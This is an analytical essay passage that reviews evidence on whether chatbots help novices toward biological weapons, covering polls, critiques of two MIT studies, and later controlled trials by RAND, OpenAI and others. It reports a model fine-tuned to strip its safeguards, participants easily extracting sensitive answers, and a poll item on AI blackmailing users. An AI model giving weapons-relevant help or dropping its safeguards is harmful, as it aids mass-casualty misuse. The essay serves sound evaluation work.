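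The pollsters asked whether people believed that, within the next few years, AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous," such as developing "biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users." Sixty-three percent of adults said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure. Among the 1,700 registered voters in the sample, 66 percent said yes.

These numbers do not show that 63 percent of Americans worry about AI and biological weapons, because someone who thought only of blackmail or nuclear weapons would also have answered yes. The question was about what could happen, not how likely it is or how much it troubles people, and its wording supplied the alarming examples. It also did not cover whether a chatbot could help an untrained person.

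Other polls are even less specific:

- In August 2023, two months after the first stories, YouGov found that 62 percent of registered voters were mostly or somewhat concerned about the growth of AI, as WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported. About three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.
- In a February 2024 questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2024) gave attacks on energy grids and the takeover of military weapons systems as its examples of what "bad actors" might do with AI.
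- Morning Consult surveyed more than 2,000 registered voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to the group's undated summary, MacKenzie's *Poll*, 76 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States.
- In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI among US adults, and linked the concern to jobs, politics, the military and data centers.

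None of these results can be traced to the MIT stories. The Bullfinch poll took place 27 months after the June coverage, and by then people had also heard about AI risks from company executives, politicians and other news reports. Pollsters would have needed to ask the same question before June 2023 to show that opinion had changed. They would also have needed to ask who had seen the stories to connect a change with them. Even then, people who follow AI news closely may have been more worried to begin with. A survey experiment could avoid this problem by showing an article about the study to a random half of the respondents and comparing their answers with the other half's.

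## Critics' reviews, the authors' revisions and later controlled trials

Critics of the MIT papers mainly objected that neither study had a control group of people with only search engines and textbooks. A colleague of the researchers raised this objection, as did defenders of open models, and one author of the October paper accepted much of it. Other groups began publishing full studies with control groups in January 2024.

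### The missing control group

Jeff Kaufman, the SecureBio employee who blogs as jefftk, wrote in *Public Weights?* that he thought the October paper was trying to make two points at once. The first was that anyone can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, which he thought the paper showed "pretty well." The second was that the models of the time, once stripped, already helped people find the key information for causing a pandemic. He argued that the team could have learned whether a model was willing and able to answer by asking it, so a hackathon made sense only as a test of the second point, and that test needed a group without an LLM.

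Kaufman guessed that such a group would have done "quite a bit worse," though a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17 percent. He added that even a control group would be an imperfect guide, since outside a hackathon people can take a biology class or pay an expert to answer questions.

One of the October authors replied to critics at length, without speaking for the whole team. The co-author agreed that a Google control group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and disclosed that the team had considered one and decided against it. The co-author also agreed that a significant rise in risk from the open models of 2023 "does not follow from the paper," but maintained that the argument about future models still stood, because people use LLMs as "cheap domain experts" and not just to look things up. The co-author asked whether skeptics would bet that LLMs will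 have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years, and said that those who wouldn't should explain why weapons research would be different.

That is a good challenge, but it rests on the general progress of AI, not on the hackathon. The co-author also partly conceded this, saying the team could perhaps have made its case without an experiment but thought policymakers would find that version less clear.

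### 1a3orn's review of the evidence

The most thorough critique was *Propaganda or Science*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn that was circulating by early November 2023. It proposes two tests for any claim that open models make biological weapons more likely:

- The "Principle of Substitution" asks whether an LLM provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere. There is no point in stopping a model from explaining gunpowder if an encyclopedia does so.
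- The "Blocker Principle" asks whether missing information is what really stops people. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

The June paper fails the first test because it had no control group. 1a3orn claimed to have found most of the paper's alarming material with "a handful of Google searches," but this is also weak evidence, since someone who has read the paper already knows what to look for. Neither MIT paper addressed the second test, because neither study involved laboratory work.

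The October authors had anticipated the first objection by arguing that LLMs make public information easier to use. 1a3orn answered by rewriting their paragraph as if Google were new, replacing LLMs with "Google search" and the web with printed journals. The argument reads just as well, yet few people would ban search engines because of it. The parody leaves out a chatbot's ability to answer follow-up questions, but it shows that the argument needed a measurement of how much easier LLMs make the information to use.

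More broadly, 1a3orn criticized how policy papers used this research. 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and wrote that the citations gave "an illusion of evidence." Some led to statements by Anthropic without the underlying data. One led to a discussion paper that called it an "open question" whether LLMs teach such topics better than search engines do. The only experiment on the question was the June paper. The report cited it twice, once for the claim that models could materially assist weapons development and once for the claim that they could reduce the expertise needed.

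This charge holds up well, and one of the report's co-authors called the criticism of the biological sources valid. But 1a3orn went too far in describing the report as a case for banning open models. As other readers pointed out, the report says in a footnote that it does not claim existing models are too risky, and it recommends that developers assess each model before release. 1a3orn later agreed that the essay should have paid more attention to the distinction between current and future models.

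The essay's complaint about funding is more speculative. By 1a3orn's count, Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which had also cited the June paper. 1a3orn wrote that the funder may have sincerely wanted an answer and mistakenly paid for experiments that could not give one, or may have wanted papers to cite in support of a policy it already favored.

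The funding pattern is real, but nothing in the essay shows intent. An employee of another organization funded by Open Philanthropy commented that they could recall only one project the funder had asked for. The employee also noted that Open Philanthropy had supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where the researcher whose work 1a3orn cites to argue that knowledge is not the main obstacle was based. The lack of a control group is a flaw no matter who funded the research.

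### Secrecy and liability

Some replies concerned what the authors could safely publish. A SecureBio employee agreed with 1a3orn that none of the papers showed a present increase in risk, but said that people in biosecurity base their views partly on details they consider too dangerous to share. The employee admitted that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong, and that outsiders can't correct the mistake. 1a3orn replied that an organization asking for new laws based on secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach," and should publish the rest of its reasoning in full and pay critics it trusts to check the work. That standard seems fair, and it would not require anyone to publish instructions for obtaining a virus.

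Others objected to 1a3orn's use of the word "criminalizing", since the October paper had proposed liability and compulsory insurance for open models. 1a3orn thought the effect would be the same, and argued that if the government had required catastrophe insurance for open-source software in 1995, almost nobody would have released any. The paper's co-authors expected insurance to be cheap for any model that tests showed to be safe, though one of them acknowledged that such tests needed much more work. Until good tests exist, insurers would have to guess at the risk, and 1a3orn's prediction looks plausible for the most capable models. The paper can also be read more strictly, because it calls avoiding the spread of weights "the only way" to prevent mass harm from AI misuse.

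### What the authors changed

After the first criticisms, a co-author acknowledged that the team had not distinguished clearly enough between current and future models, and promised revisions. Gopal and colleagues posted a second version on November 1, two days after Esvelt announced the paper. Readers can still find the first version's abstract in forum posts and compare it with the revised one.

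| Part of the paper | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "the weights of large language models" | "the weights of future large language models" |
| Question in the abstract | Whether the spread of weights will "help future malicious actors inflict mass death" | Whether it will help malicious actors "leverage more capable future models" to do so |
| Models in the abstract's conclusion | "advanced foundation models" | "future, more capable foundation models" |
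| What their release would spread | "knowledge sufficient to acquire pandemic agents" | "capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents" |
| The altered model | A version "that we tuned to remove safeguards" | A version "tuned to remove censorship" |

Most of these changes are improvements. The new title makes readers less likely to think the paper is about Llama-2, and dropping "we" is more accurate because other developers had removed the refusals. The change from "knowledge" to "capabilities" is for the worse, because it broadens the claim even though the hackathon tested only whether people could gather knowledge. The team did not add a control group.

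The revised paper also says that the extra training on virology papers "did not appreciably increase the accuracy or capabilities" of the Spicy model. This responds to critics who had complained that the team trained the model on published virology and then blamed the model for reproducing it. 1a3orn said the statement was new and objected that the paper includes no experiment comparing the model before and after the training. The acknowledgments thank volunteers who tested "our earlier models," so the authors may have had some evidence for the statement, but they did not publish it.

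1a3orn concluded, mischievously, that if such training does not help, developers could leave virology out of a model and then release it safely. One very cheap round of training is too little evidence for that, and a better-funded attempt might well do more.

### The first control groups

Two studies in January 2024 supplied the missing comparison, using models from the same period as the MIT papers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the RAND Corporation in which 36 people worked in teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two LLMs. On the judges' nine-point scale, teams with the first LLM scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, so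 either could easily have been due to chance. No team produced a plan that the judges thought likely to work.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half had the internet alone and half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive. The company had a reason to prefer a reassuring answer because it was testing its own product, but it reported that the scores had risen.

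These two studies are the best for judging the 2023 headlines because they tested the chatbots that the headlines were about. Neither supports the claim that those chatbots let untrained people create pandemic viruses. The students in OpenAI's study were most like the MIT class, and they gained the least. Both studies involved only written answers, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that anyone could make a virus.

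Some reporters then exaggerated in the opposite direction. DailyAI summed up the RAND result by saying that ChatGPT "isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google," even though it had just noted that RAND had not named the models. It also said the teams with an LLM produced slightly less viable plans, which was true of only one of the two LLMs. The Decoder was more careful than it had been in June 2023 and quoted OpenAI's phrase about a mild uplift.

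A headline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could help bioterrorists. This is a better summary than DailyAI's because it leaves room for later models, but it still treats a failure to find an effect as proof that there was none. Walsh (2024) explained in the same magazine that March that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. The problem is worse for RAND than for OpenAI because RAND scored whole teams, so it had far fewer than 36 results to compare.

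### Newer models and written tests

By 2025, the models had improved a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of computer-based problems. The team came mainly from the company Scale AI and from SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the 2023 papers. This time there was a control group, which had only the internet. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the hardest tasks. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate as the control group (95 percent confidence interval, 2.6 to 6.9 times).

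On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with LLMs also beat the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use LLMs, which makes the result less impressive. The LLMs often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests participants sometimes ignored good answers or made them worse.

The study has other weaknesses. Ten people without a science or engineering background did most of the written and multiple-choice work, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each. Some participants found a few of the test questions online. These problems probably don't fully explain an effect this large, but they may make the estimate of its size inaccurate.

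Zhang's study is much stronger evidence than the MIT classroom exercise that chatbots give beginners expert-level information. This evidence applies to the models of 2025, so it does not show that the 2023 headlines were right. The study also casts doubt on the October paper's assumption that future models would have safeguards that work. Almost 90 percent of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, and the main models they used were not open-weight.

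### Newer models in the laboratory

Growing a virus takes much more than getting answers to questions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports the first laboratory evidence, from a pilot study in which ten participants tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with AI did somewhat better, but ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

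A far larger trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, citing the June paper for the belief they set out to test. Their research group, Active Site, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters for dangerous biology were off. Over eight weeks, participants tried to teach themselves tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus commonly used in gene therapy. Staff judging the results did not know who had used an LLM.

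Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). In the LLM group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also tended to get further through each task before failing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

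Chatbots much better than those of June 2023 had no clear effect two years later, even with a laboratory and materials provided. They should have had one if The Decoder's headline about "people with no lab training" had been true at the time. The five successes without an LLM suggest that the internet was enough for a few determined beginners, as 1a3orn had argued, and that a lack of laboratory training is not a complete barrier. However, none of these beginners had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks.

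The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them, but there were so few successes that a study of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about a third of the time. When they pooled all the tasks afterward, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

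The result still surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had expected 27 percent of the LLM group and 12 percent of the others to finish the core tasks. In a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors reported that several people had lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The author also warned that such trials may underestimate what a model can do for someone who has learned to use it well. Forty percent of the LLM group, for instance, never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine.

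The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) sensibly considered the Zhang and Hong studies together, since one measures knowledge and the other measures what people can do with it. But it made some small errors. It described all 153 laboratory participants as undergraduates, when about a fifth were not, and it called both studies randomized trials, although Zhang's team alternated the conditions for its ten non-technical participants.

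### Why the chatbots did not help more

Some people took the laboratory trial as proof that biology depends on "tacit knowledge," the practical skill that a person learns by doing, while others thought the models had not been good enough. SecureBio and RAND researchers found support for the second view when they went back through the participants' chats and notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In one core task, participants had to work out a plan on the computer before starting the laboratory work, and the models often gave them bad advice. Of the 60 people with LLMs who requested materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29, or 41 percent, succeeded.

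That figure probably overstates how well the average beginner would do, because people who spotted a bad plan may also have been more careful in the lab. But the reanalysis shows that some failures that looked like clumsiness began with wrong answers from a chatbot. The team reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Only another trial with people can show whether better advice would lead to more successes.

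SecureBio has also challenged the Blocker Principle more directly. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to protect them. They base this on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is relevant expertise but not a measurement. Hong's trial offers some support to both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill the researchers had expected to be difficult, but very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

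It is also uncertain how much a larger effect would matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a collective judgment about a rare event, with little past data to check it against.
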